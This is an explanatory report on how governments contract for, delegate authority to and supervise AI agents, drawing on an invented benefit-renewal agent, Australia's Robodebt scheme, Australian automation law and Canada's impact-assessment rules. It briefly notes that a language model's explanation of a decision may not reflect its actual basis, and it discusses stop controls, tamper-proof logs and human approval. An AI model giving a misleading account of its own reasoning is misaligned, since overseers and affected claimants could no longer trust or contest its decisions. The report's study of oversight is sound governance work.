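# AI agents in government decisions: conditions of purchase, delegation and human oversight

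## What it means for a government to buy, authorise and supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps, uses tools and takes actions in other systems toward a goal, with limited human direction. Governments have begun to test and buy agents, including for decisions about benefits, licences, enforcement and defence. With ordinary decision software, an official usually reads the output and then acts on it, whereas an agent can itself send a letter, change a record or stop a payment. A public body that wants to use an agent must work out what to require from the supplier, how much authority to delegate, what a human supervisor can realistically do while the agent runs, and whom to tell about its use.

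### Scoring models, chatbots and agents

The word "AI" covers very different technologies, and researchers often blur the differences. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 of the field's most cited papers and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support. They divide government systems into five classes according to what each makes possible for officials and citizens: rules that programmers write by hand, statistical models that an expert can inspect, models too complex to inspect, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agents.

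Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a scoring model to rate a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and auditors can see which variables push a score up. The US Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out disability claims that look very likely to succeed and already have medical evidence available, so that staff can settle them quickly. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) studied three years of the US government's published lists of its AI uses. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, they point out that this kind of sorting shapes outcomes before any official opens the case, even where a person makes the final decision.

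A chatbot produces text. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners bad legal advice, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. This advice could hurt someone only if an employer believed it and acted on it.

Developers usually make an agent by using software to connect a general-purpose model to tools, such as a database query, an email account or a form in a case-management system. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the process repeats until the task ends or something halts it. Rystrøm and colleagues give Estonia's Bürokratt as an early example. It began as a chatbot with hand-written rules. Its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's databases to handle harder requests, and the long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

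An AI agent works out its own sequence of steps, which may differ from one case to the next. Ordinary software can also act without a person, but it follows fixed rules. A benefits program from the 1990s could stop a payment overnight under a rule that a programmer had written and a lawyer could read. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that checking individual outputs afterwards is no longer enough, and that officials have to judge whether the limits around a whole process are adequate and monitor the process as it runs. They also say that no current evaluation accurately captures how well agents do administrative work, so a buyer cannot rely on a test score to determine this.

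### A running example: renewing a disability benefit

Later sections return to an invented case in which a benefits agency uses an agent to handle renewals of a disability allowance, which claimants must renew every three years. The agent reads the claimant's file, compares the medical evidence with the eligibility rules, and writes to the claimant for any missing document. It reads any reply, then proposes renewing the award, renewing it at a different rate, or ending it. If the agency has allowed it to, the agent also opens the payment system and stops the payment.

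Suppose one claimant has moved house. The agent writes to her old address, waits 28 days, records that she did not reply, and proposes ending the award. No component has broken, and each step looks reasonable by itself. If the agent can only propose, an officer may spot a newer address on a hospital letter in the file, but if it can stop payments itself, the claimant first hears of the problem when the money does not arrive.

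Stopping her payment is a high-impact decision, meaning a government decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's rights, money, safety or access to services. The letter asking her for a document started the 28-day clock, although it looks harmless by comparison. An officer who looks only at the last step will see a claimant who seems to have ignored a reasonable request.

### How contract, delegation and oversight depend on each other

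Contract terms set out what the supplier must build, disclose and permit. Delegation means giving an official or a system authority to act within stated limits, while responsibility stays with the person or body that delegated it. Oversight means checking, correcting and stopping the agent once it is running. Procurement staff, lawyers and operational managers may each handle one of these, so they can easily miss how much the three depend on each other.

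The officer who oversees the renewals may find one morning that the agent has stopped forty payments overnight, when five would be normal. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, she can halt it only if the contract provides a stop control that agency staff can operate. To find out what happened, she needs an audit log that records what the agent read, did and had permission to do, stored where the agent cannot change it. The agency must have the right to read the log, and she must be able to understand it. She also needs the authority to suspend the service. If only a director may do that and the director is on leave, she cannot act for the forty claimants, even with a good log and a working stop control.

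An agency's policy limits also depend on how the agent is configured. An agency can adopt a policy that the agent may propose outcomes but never stop a payment. That policy does not restrain the agent until someone, often the supplier, configures its account so that the payment system rejects its instructions to stop payments. A list of permitted actions (what an agent may do, with which systems and data, and when it must stop and ask) therefore has to work as a technical specification as well as a statement of authority.

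Existing government oversight habits fit AI agents poorly. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, treat seeing what an agent is doing as a precondition for intervening. They interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies, who said that compliance checks were triggered by a new project, a new kind of data, or a move from prototype to wider use, and mostly ended once a project was approved. The six officials all came through one training course, so they cannot represent the German state, let alone others. Still, the mismatch is easy to recognise, since an agent produces events all day long. Schmitz and colleagues infer that much of the oversight must move to the departments that use the agent, though they expect some central control to remain, partly because working beside the technology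 may influence the staff who check it.

A survey of US federal agencies suggests that they often have some controls on AI agents without others. Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) reports answers from more than 200 technology executives in March 2026. Almost 90% said they required logs of all agent actions. Only 44% said their agencies put liability or responsibility clauses for AI vendors into contracts, 29% had documented procedures for a "kill switch", and 6% had a framework for governing vendors. The figures need some caution because ServiceNow, a software company with an interest in the market, commissioned the survey, and the research firm that ran it belongs to the article's publisher. Some answers also seem inconsistent, since 78% claimed a structured review process after incidents but 8% had a defined framework for responding to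 one. Still, executives have little reason to understate their own controls, so the true share with documented stop procedures is probably no higher than reported.

Jesse Lambert, a consultant who advises federal agencies, writes in Nextgov/FCW's *Why access to AI does not equal federal mission capability* that agencies often discover the gap between access and capability only after a pilot has shown technical promise, when they have to fit the pilot to real contracting and oversight. He suggests asking early which controls over data, outputs and changes to the model the contract secures, and who is responsible for oversight once the pilot ends. A contract clause proposed by the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, prompted the article.

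### The language of purchasing

A solicitation is the document in which an agency describes what it wants and invites suppliers to make offers. Bidders base their prices on the requirements in the solicitation, so an agency that asks for a stop control only after signing will have to negotiate for it with a single supplier and little leverage. A clause is one term of the resulting contract, often standard text that the agency's own rules require. The supplier's terms of service are its standard conditions for all customers. They commonly restrict how customers may use the product and may allow the supplier to change it, so a careful contract states which document prevails if the two conflict.

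Two kinds of company can be involved in supplying an agent. The model maker, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model. The integrator turns the model into a working system, which for the renewal agent means connecting it to the case files and the payment system, writing its instructions and maintaining it. One firm may do both jobs. Often the agency has a contract only with the integrator. For example, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) refers to Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude through a contract with the software company Palantir.

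A flow-down is a contract term that the main supplier must also impose on its subcontractors. Suppose the benefits agency's contract with the integrator requires 30 days' notice before anyone changes the model. Without a flow-down, that term binds only the integrator. The model maker could release a new version that makes the agent read medical letters a little differently, and the integrator would learn of it at the same time as everyone else. A flow-down would require the integrator to obtain the same promise from the model maker. A large model maker with standard terms may refuse, and the agency would then have to choose between a weaker promise and a different supplier.

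Working out who caused an error is difficult even with good contracts. Rystrøm and colleagues describe responsibility as spread across model developers, platform providers and the public bodies that deploy the system, each with partial control. A discriminatory result might come from the training data, the model's design or the wording of the instructions. Outside firms are usually involved. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses whose entries gave details of development.

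Governments also buy directly from model makers, sometimes for almost nothing. Green and Hahm (2026) report in *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* that Anthropic offered its products to all three branches of the US government for $1 in August 2025, and that OpenAI and Google made similar agreements. A shared federal security programme, FedRAMP, lets agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud product. Green and Hahm, who are practising lawyers, object that this settles questions of risk and reliability before an agency understands the limits of what it proposes to do. The objection has more force for agents than for office chatbots. In the benefits agency's case, a security assessment of the model's cloud service would not establish whether 28 days is long enough to wait for a letter.

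### Approval before the act, supervision during it

Human approval, often called "human in the loop", means that a person must agree before a particular action takes effect. Human supervision, or "human on the loop", means that a person watches an agent that acts by itself and can intervene or stop it. The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. If an agent decides to stop a claimant's payment, the payment continues under approval until an officer signs, but stops under supervision unless an officer notices and intervenes in time.

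Approval takes staff time in proportion to the number of cases, and staff time is usually what the agency hoped to save. An officer with two hundred proposals to review may also start approving them by reflex, a form of automation bias that a later section examines through experiments. Supervision takes less labour but requires alerts for unusual cases, a stop control that works within minutes, and a quick way to restore a payment. An agency can combine the two, for example by requiring approval before the agent ends an award but only supervising its requests for documents. Some governments have gone further and graded agents by level of autonomy.

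US federal executives describe a mixture of this kind. In a survey reported by Government Executive, 79% said their agencies required approval of every AI action for national security, critical infrastructure and emergency response data. For benefits claims and agency finances, 78% said their agencies required approval only before high-risk actions. More than 90% favoured periodic check-ins for data of low or moderate risk. Periodic check-ins are weaker than human supervision in the sense used here, because the reviewer cannot stop what the agent does between them.

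### What the buyer, the claimant and the public each need to know

The buyer needs technical and commercial detail: an agent system card (the supplier's document stating an agent's capabilities, limits, tests and known failures), access to the logs, and prompt notice of changes and incidents. The claimant doesn't need most of that, but she does need to know that her payment will stop, on what ground, whether a person looked at the case, and how to contest it. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's account of a decision may not reflect the actual basis for it, so the agency should check any explanation the agent writes for her against the record of what the agent read and did.

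The public, including legislators and journalists, needs to know that the system exists, what it is for and how much it may do alone. Some governments therefore publish a register of the algorithmic or AI systems they use, with a standard set of facts about each. Das and colleagues show that the US federal form for 2025 added "agentic AI" as a category but dropped a question from the 2024 form about whether a system could act without direct human involvement. More than 60% of answers to that question had been "no". Readers of the newer list can learn that an agency calls its system agentic but still not know whether a person is involved before the system's output affects a citizen.

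### How far governments already use agents

Official counts mostly cover AI of every kind, not only agents. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 710 two years earlier, according to Das and colleagues. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), classes a use as "pre-deployment" if it is in development or acquisition, a "pilot" if it runs in a limited test capacity, and deployed if it actively supports an agency's work. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* gives a combined total of 1,818 pilots and deployed uses. Among entries that gave a stage, Brookings found that nearly 60% were in pilot or pre-deployment. The list excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it omits some of the most serious uses.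 A pilot can still affect claimants, since a trial of the renewal agent in one region could stop real payments there.

Survey estimates of how many governments use AI agents vary widely. Government Executive reports that 15% of federal respondents are implementing agents or have finished doing so, and that another 53% are exploring them or planning pilots. In a survey of 251 public-sector leaders commissioned by Google Cloud, 55% said their organisations already use agents. Route Fifty's *Most government leaders say they outpace private sector on AI adoption* (2026) puts the figure at 82%, citing research by IDC for Salesforce, which says the sample was 118 leaders in US federal, state and local government. All three sponsors sell software to governments. The surveys also used different samples, and "adopted" may cover anything from an office assistant to a system that handles cases. The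 15% figure is the most useful because that survey separated planning from implementation, though it still includes work under way.

In New Zealand, 59 government organisations reported 545 uses of AI in the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. Of these, 167 were in operation, three times the previous figure. Agentic AI was the third most common technology, after generative AI and natural language processing, but the agency does not separate planned agents from live ones. Most uses across all technologies aimed to help government employees with efficiency and back-office work, although more than half also supported public services directly or indirectly.

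Benefits agencies already use AI, but mostly older types than agents. Brookings counts 17 AI uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing. The disability models that Das and colleagues describe there sort claims for quick decision or flag likely errors for closer review. An agent authorised to stop a payment would have much more power than either kind of model.

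## Australia: Robodebt and the law on who makes an automated decision

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automation to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and applied fixed rules, so it was not an AI agent. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that it "was not technically an AI system". Even so, Australian lawyers still argue about automated decisions largely by reference to it.

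### How averaging produced debts

For most working-age welfare payments in Australia, the amount depends on the recipient's earnings in each fortnight. The tax office usually received one total from each employer for the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, compared those totals with the earnings that recipients had reported, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. When the two differed, it asked the recipient to explain. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips from years before, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of her employment, which could cover the whole year, and recalculated her benefit using that average. If the new figure was lower than what she had been paid, the difference became a debt.

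Suppose a student works full time for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claims no benefit. After the job ends, she earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, reports this correctly, and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. In this simplified version of the income test, the first A$100 of fortnightly income does not count, and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit would have been lower by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

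Averaging would also have produced a false debt if she had stayed registered with Centrelink all year. Her benefit would have been zero in the working fortnights and A$550 in the others, A$7,150 in total. Averaging would allow her A$100 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$2,600, so the false debt would be A$4,550. A benefit cannot fall below zero, so under the real rules high earnings in March do not reduce the benefit for August. Averaging moves the surplus earnings from March into August, where they reduce a payment she was entitled to.

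Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and few people on these benefits earn steadily. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. He points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students fare especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* reports that he thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he noticed the apparent mistake in 2017.

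### The scale of the scheme and the warnings against it

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court gave slightly higher figures when he approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021). He said the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000. The government undertook to refund that money and agreed to pay another A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to a second settlement of A$475 million. The scheme was meant to save money but had a net cost of A$565 million, a figure that Australian Greens' *Robodebt* attributes to the Royal Commission.

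Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day she delivered her report. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that her witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

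Before 2015, Centrelink staff investigated mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payroll records. They rarely used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it. Press reports from early 2017 put the old process at about 20,000 reviews a year and the new one at about 20,000 letters a week. The department reached that volume by removing the staff who had gathered the evidence and leaving recipients to gather it themselves. The New South Wales Law Society's journal, LSJ, describes this as a shift in the onus of proof. By law, Centrelink had to be satisfied that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. In practice, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from an employer that had closed.

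The government had legal advice against the scheme before it began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging was inconsistent with it, but the proposal ministers considered in 2015 indicated that no change in the law was needed. In 2018 an outside firm concluded in a draft advice that averaging had no legal basis, and officials never asked for a final version. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against it. By then a tribunal had rejected averaged debts many times. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level of review and the department did not appeal, so each ruling helped hardly anyone except the person who had brought the case.

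The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which respond to these events. It recommended that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to ministers with the proposal. Within three months, departments should either finalise draft legal advice or record why they have not. The tribunal's successor should publish significant first-level decisions on social security.

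Sun's summary of the report's message, "there should have been a human in the loop", is only partly right. An official who relied on the same average would have had no better evidence, and the debt would have been just as unlawful. Human approval would have helped if the official had the time to get payroll records and the authority to drop the case.

### Whose decision it is when a computer decides

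Australian statutes normally give a power to an office-holder, who in social security is the Secretary, the head of the department. The Secretary cannot personally decide millions of claims, so he or she delegates the power in writing to officials. For some powers, the courts let officials act in the office-holder's name without a written delegation. In both cases a person exercises the power, and Parliament knows whom to hold responsible.

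A computer is not a person and cannot receive a delegation in this sense, so Parliament has used a legal fiction. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary arrange for the use of computer programs, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions, and treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own. Lawyers call this a deeming provision. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to the Senate from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, reports that federal statutes contained 46 such provisions by 2024. Parliament added them one at a time, often without safeguards.

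A deeming provision identifies the decision-maker but does not improve the decision. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt but could not make the scheme lawful, because the Secretary had no power to claim a debt without evidence of one.

The words "under the Secretary's control" could be hard to satisfy when the program is an agent. In the 1990s a department ran its own program on its own machines, but the agent that renews disability allowances in the earlier example may run on a model that its maker can update without asking the agency. No court appears to have decided how much control section 6A requires. An agency that wanted to rely on the section would be safer with a contract that fixed the model version, required notice of changes and gave its own staff the power to stop the agent.

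### Pintarich and the mental process

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a computer-generated letter whose legal status was not settled by any deeming provision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large sum in interest, which he had asked the tax office to waive. An officer entered some details into a template system and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and described that figure as including interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

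The Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter to Pintarich was an outward expression, but the officer had never reached the conclusion stated in it. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed while departments handed more of their decision-making to machines. He would have judged from the circumstances, viewed objectively, whether the office had made a decision, and he objected to an authority disowning something it had sent out in the form of a decision. The High Court declined to hear an appeal, so the majority's view stands.

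The majority's position has some merit. Public officials hold powers on trust under a statute, and courts are reluctant to let a clerical slip give away what the statute requires officials to collect. In private law, the party that deployed the machine is more likely to bear the consequences of its mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

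But the majority's test has awkward results for agents. If the renewal agent writes to a claimant that the agency has renewed her award for three years, and no officer has seen the file, the agency could say a month later that it never made a decision, unless a deeming provision applies. If the agent instead writes to stop her payment, the same reasoning helps her in one way, because the agency has withheld money without deciding to. It may also hurt her, because statutory rights of review usually begin with a "decision", and she may first have to prove that there was one. On Justice Kerr's approach both letters would count as decisions, so she could hold the agency to the first and seek review of the second.

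Where section 6A applies, it removes most of this difficulty, because Parliament has accepted that a program can make a decision. But the section may not cover every step leading to that decision. The agent's letter asking for a missing document is probably not a decision in law, even though the 28-day period runs from it.

Human approval also supplies the mental process, provided the officer considers the case. If she approves without thinking, a claimant's lawyer could reasonably question whether she reached a conclusion.

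### From a formula to a discretion

Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, so anyone with the statute, a calculator and a few sample cases could show that averaging produced false debts. Discretionary decisions are different because the law leaves the official a choice or requires a judgement about the individual. Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented benefit. If the only condition is appearing in a database of citizens, a computer can check it as well as an official can. If the person must also be at risk of poverty, someone has to weigh their circumstances.

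The renewal agent would constantly face this kind of question. Suppose the rules let an officer accept late evidence if the claimant has a good reason. An agent can read a claimant's explanation that she was in hospital and compare it with her discharge letter, which the Robodebt system could not do. But it could also accept her reason and reject a similar one from another claimant because he expressed it badly. A tribunal would have no formula to rule unlawful, and proving the error would require comparing many cases from the agency's audit log.

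Brennan and colleagues conclude that discretionary decisions are "fundamentally ill-suited to automation", however sophisticated the system. They rely mainly on legal principle and ombudsmen's advice, and do not test current language models on such cases. But nobody has good evidence for the opposite view either, and an agency that wants to automate a power over someone's income should have to produce it. They also quote the New South Wales Ombudsman's warning that if staff stop exercising genuine discretion once a system is introduced, the results are unlawful, which applies even when an official remains in place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found a similar problem in 2025. Parliament had given officials discretion over cancelling some jobseekers' payments, but the department's system continued to cancel them automatically.

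Parliament has nevertheless moved towards automated discretion in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. A bill introduced in 2026 lets the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allows this. The bill as introduced also lets the minister add any provision of the scheme's Act to the list of powers that can be automated, by legislative instrument.

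Under the bill, only the chief executive can replace a computer's result with a better one, and the chief executive cannot delegate that task. An officer who noticed a newer address on a hospital letter could not correct the decision under that provision. The chief executive need not consider every request, and Brennan and colleagues fear that the arrangement also cuts off internal review, because the existing Act bars chief executives from reviewing their own decisions. They also point out that the bill's text does not require human oversight of the final decision, although the government's explanatory memorandum describes it as an appropriate check.

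### Does administrative law justify delegation to an agent?

Legislatures already delegate power to bodies that they cannot fully supervise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses this as a model for delegating to AI. An expert agency knows more than the legislature that created it, and its aims may drift from its public purpose. To manage this risk, American administrative law requires the legislature to provide a guiding principle for each grant of power and clear authority for the most important questions. The agency must give its true reasons, based on a record, and let affected people be heard, and courts can review its decisions. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution standard is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence. Caputo suggests that the same procedures could make some delegation to AI acceptable, but calls the analysis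 preliminary. He is writing about tasks such as setting risk thresholds for AI companies, so applying the analysis to benefits decisions extends his argument.

Limits transfer well, becoming the agent's list of permitted actions, which the payment system enforces. Reasons are harder to transfer because American courts insist on the grounds on which an agency actually acted, and a language model's own account may not give them. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings will one day give better assurance than we have with human officials, but a benefits agency cannot buy that today.

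Robodebt is a useful test of review and participation because it formally provided both. The department invited recipients to respond before it raised a debt, but this shifted the burden of proof onto them. A tribunal could overturn the result, though its rulings changed nothing beyond the individual case. A right to be heard protects claimants only if their silence does not count as evidence against them. For review to protect later claimants, someone must be required to act on the pattern of rulings.

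The analogy is also incomplete, because when Parliament delegates to an agency, the people there can lose their jobs, give evidence to a Royal Commission and feel ashamed. An AI agent can do none of this, so a named official has to bear the responsibility. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want legislation drafted, accordingly covers nominating a human decision-maker for automated decisions. It also tells departments to get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a power to automate a discretion.

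The volume of decisions is a more serious objection. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts and similar processes work slowly and after the event, so they cannot match the speed and scale at which agents act. Robodebt's figures support this argument. At 20,000 letters a week, ten minutes of checking per case would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly 90 officers working full-time. Blycha and colleagues propose a technical system that registers each agent to a responsible person and checks legal limits before the agent acts, though they list empirical validation among the open questions.

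Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, instead proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems to a set standard. One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. Such an audit would have exposed Robodebt's false debts within days by testing the system on a hundred people with irregular earnings. It would still have missed the one claimant whose letter went to her old address, so someone needs to look at her file before her payments stop.

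An agency can also choose the volume of harmful acts. Brennan and colleagues would allow automated discretion where it clearly benefits the person affected, and they want more human oversight of refusals. Under this approach, the renewal agent could renew awards by itself, subject to audit, while an officer approved every reduction and termination. If most claimants still qualify, the officers' workload falls to a manageable level. The objection therefore applies to reviewing every act of a fast agent, but not to requiring a person's approval before each harmful act.

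### Where reform stands in late 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider one, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms. It also recommended considering a body to audit automated systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from late 2024. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop such a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

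Kate Chaney (2026), an independent MP, has proposed a single standard for the whole federal government, with human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The parliamentary tracking page *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 7 September and lists no stage beyond the opening of debate. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

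The NDIS bill, by contrast, has passed Parliament, with some changes accepted by the government. The chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review will follow in 2029 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The Senate amendments respond more directly to Robodebt. They require the agency to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and explain any decision to recover the money (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026). Neither summary lists any change to the power to automate discretion or to the rule that only the chief executive may correct the computer.

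Aged care has produced a similar dispute. An assessment tool sets older people's level of home support from information that human assessors collect, and the assessors cannot override it. The department had received 834 requests for review by the spring of 2026. The Senate passed a private bill to make the tool support the assessor's judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July.

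A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions those programs make or substantially assist (IDM, *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making*, 2026). Because the duty also covers programs that only assist, an agency cannot avoid it by having an officer sign each result. Some of the EU's rules, covered later, apply only to solely automated decisions. The Australian duty concerns general policies, so a claimant will not learn from them why her payment stopped.

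Even general disclosure would be an improvement. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the federal information regulator examined 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four publicly disclosed doing so, and none had published a policy on it. These reforms also concern systems that the government itself chooses to use, so they would not have governed the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal incident described in a later section.

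## Canada: impact levels, required human decisions and the guide on AI agents

Canada already has the kind of general rule that Australia is still developing. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and binds most federal departments. It was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which supports the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The Secretariat reviews the Directive every two years. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest amendments, of 24 June 2025, aimed to improve transparency, testing and monitoring and to make senior officials more accountable. The government has also published an advisory guide on AI agents.

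### Which decisions the Directive covers

The Directive applies when a department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. About 97 institutions must comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it. National security systems are also outside the Directive, although the government wants departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

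An agent that only recommends an outcome still falls under the Directive. The government's examples include a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer, and one that summarises a client's file for the officer who will decide. The Directive also covers a system that makes one of a series of decisions leading to the final one. The renewal agent would therefore be in scope even if it had no access to the payment system and an officer signed every result. A pilot is also in scope if its outputs affect real clients.

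A department does not need to assess software for clerical work, such as checking whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, applying an age limit set by regulation, or calculating a cost from a published formula. It would have a weak case for calling the renewal agent's requests for missing documents clerical, because the agent judges which evidence is missing and later treats a claimant's failure to reply as a reason to end her award.

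Robodebt would have been a harder case, because its defenders could have called income averaging a calculation. The Directive would probably still have applied. The exemption is for rules that need no judgement, and no statute told officials to average. Averaging also replaced an investigation that staff used to carry out.

### How a questionnaire produces the impact level

Before a system goes live, the department must complete and publish an impact assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built.

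If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. It then converts the score into a percentage of 169. A score up to 25% gives Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% gives Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% gives Level III (high), and anything higher gives Level IV (very high).

The example below scores the renewal agent. The maximum for each area is the tool's own, but the agent's scores are illustrative.

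| Area | Maximum | Renewal agent | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 12 | Serves people with disabilities; could attract fraud |
| System | 17 | 9 | An outside company builds and configures it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | Hard to explain; partly a trade secret |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | Concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 29 | Requires judgement; errors affect income and health |
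| Data | 55 | 30 | Uses medical records, free text and several sources |
| Total | 169 | 95 | |

A score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the agent at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 the tool deducts 15% of the score, leaving 80.75 points, or 48%, and the agent drops to Level II. The same deduction would move any system with between about 87 and 99 risk points from Level III to Level II.

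The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes mitigation questions about useful safeguards, such as whether the audit trail identifies exactly which version of the system was used for each decision, whether the department logs cases in which staff overrule the system, and whether staff are trained about automation bias. Other questions cover consultation, privacy and the publication of data-quality procedures. But the tool adds together the points for all these answers, so a department could probably reach 62 without keeping a log of overrides.

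There is a reasonable case for the deduction, because it encourages departments to build safeguards early and a well-monitored system is usually safer than a badly monitored one. However, a lower impact level removes some requirements, and the safeguards that counted towards the deduction may not serve the same purpose. For example, even an excellent audit trail can explain why a claimant lost a payment in error only after the loss has occurred.

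Departments also score themselves, so they can understate a decision's impact. The questionnaire asks whether the impacts are reversible and how long they could last. An official at the benefits agency might call the impact reversible and brief because the agency can restore a payment within a day, but a claimant who has missed her rent might face consequences for months.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no points for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a department that buys an agent built on a commercial model may not know whether the model will keep learning from use, and the rule would have it answer "no". Some questions, such as the one about bias in the training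 data, offer "unsure" as an answer.

### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets the 2023 rules beside the changes the government proposed before the 2025 amendments. The table gives the proposal's main requirements. The government renumbered some provisions in the final version, so departments should check the exact wording there.

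| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

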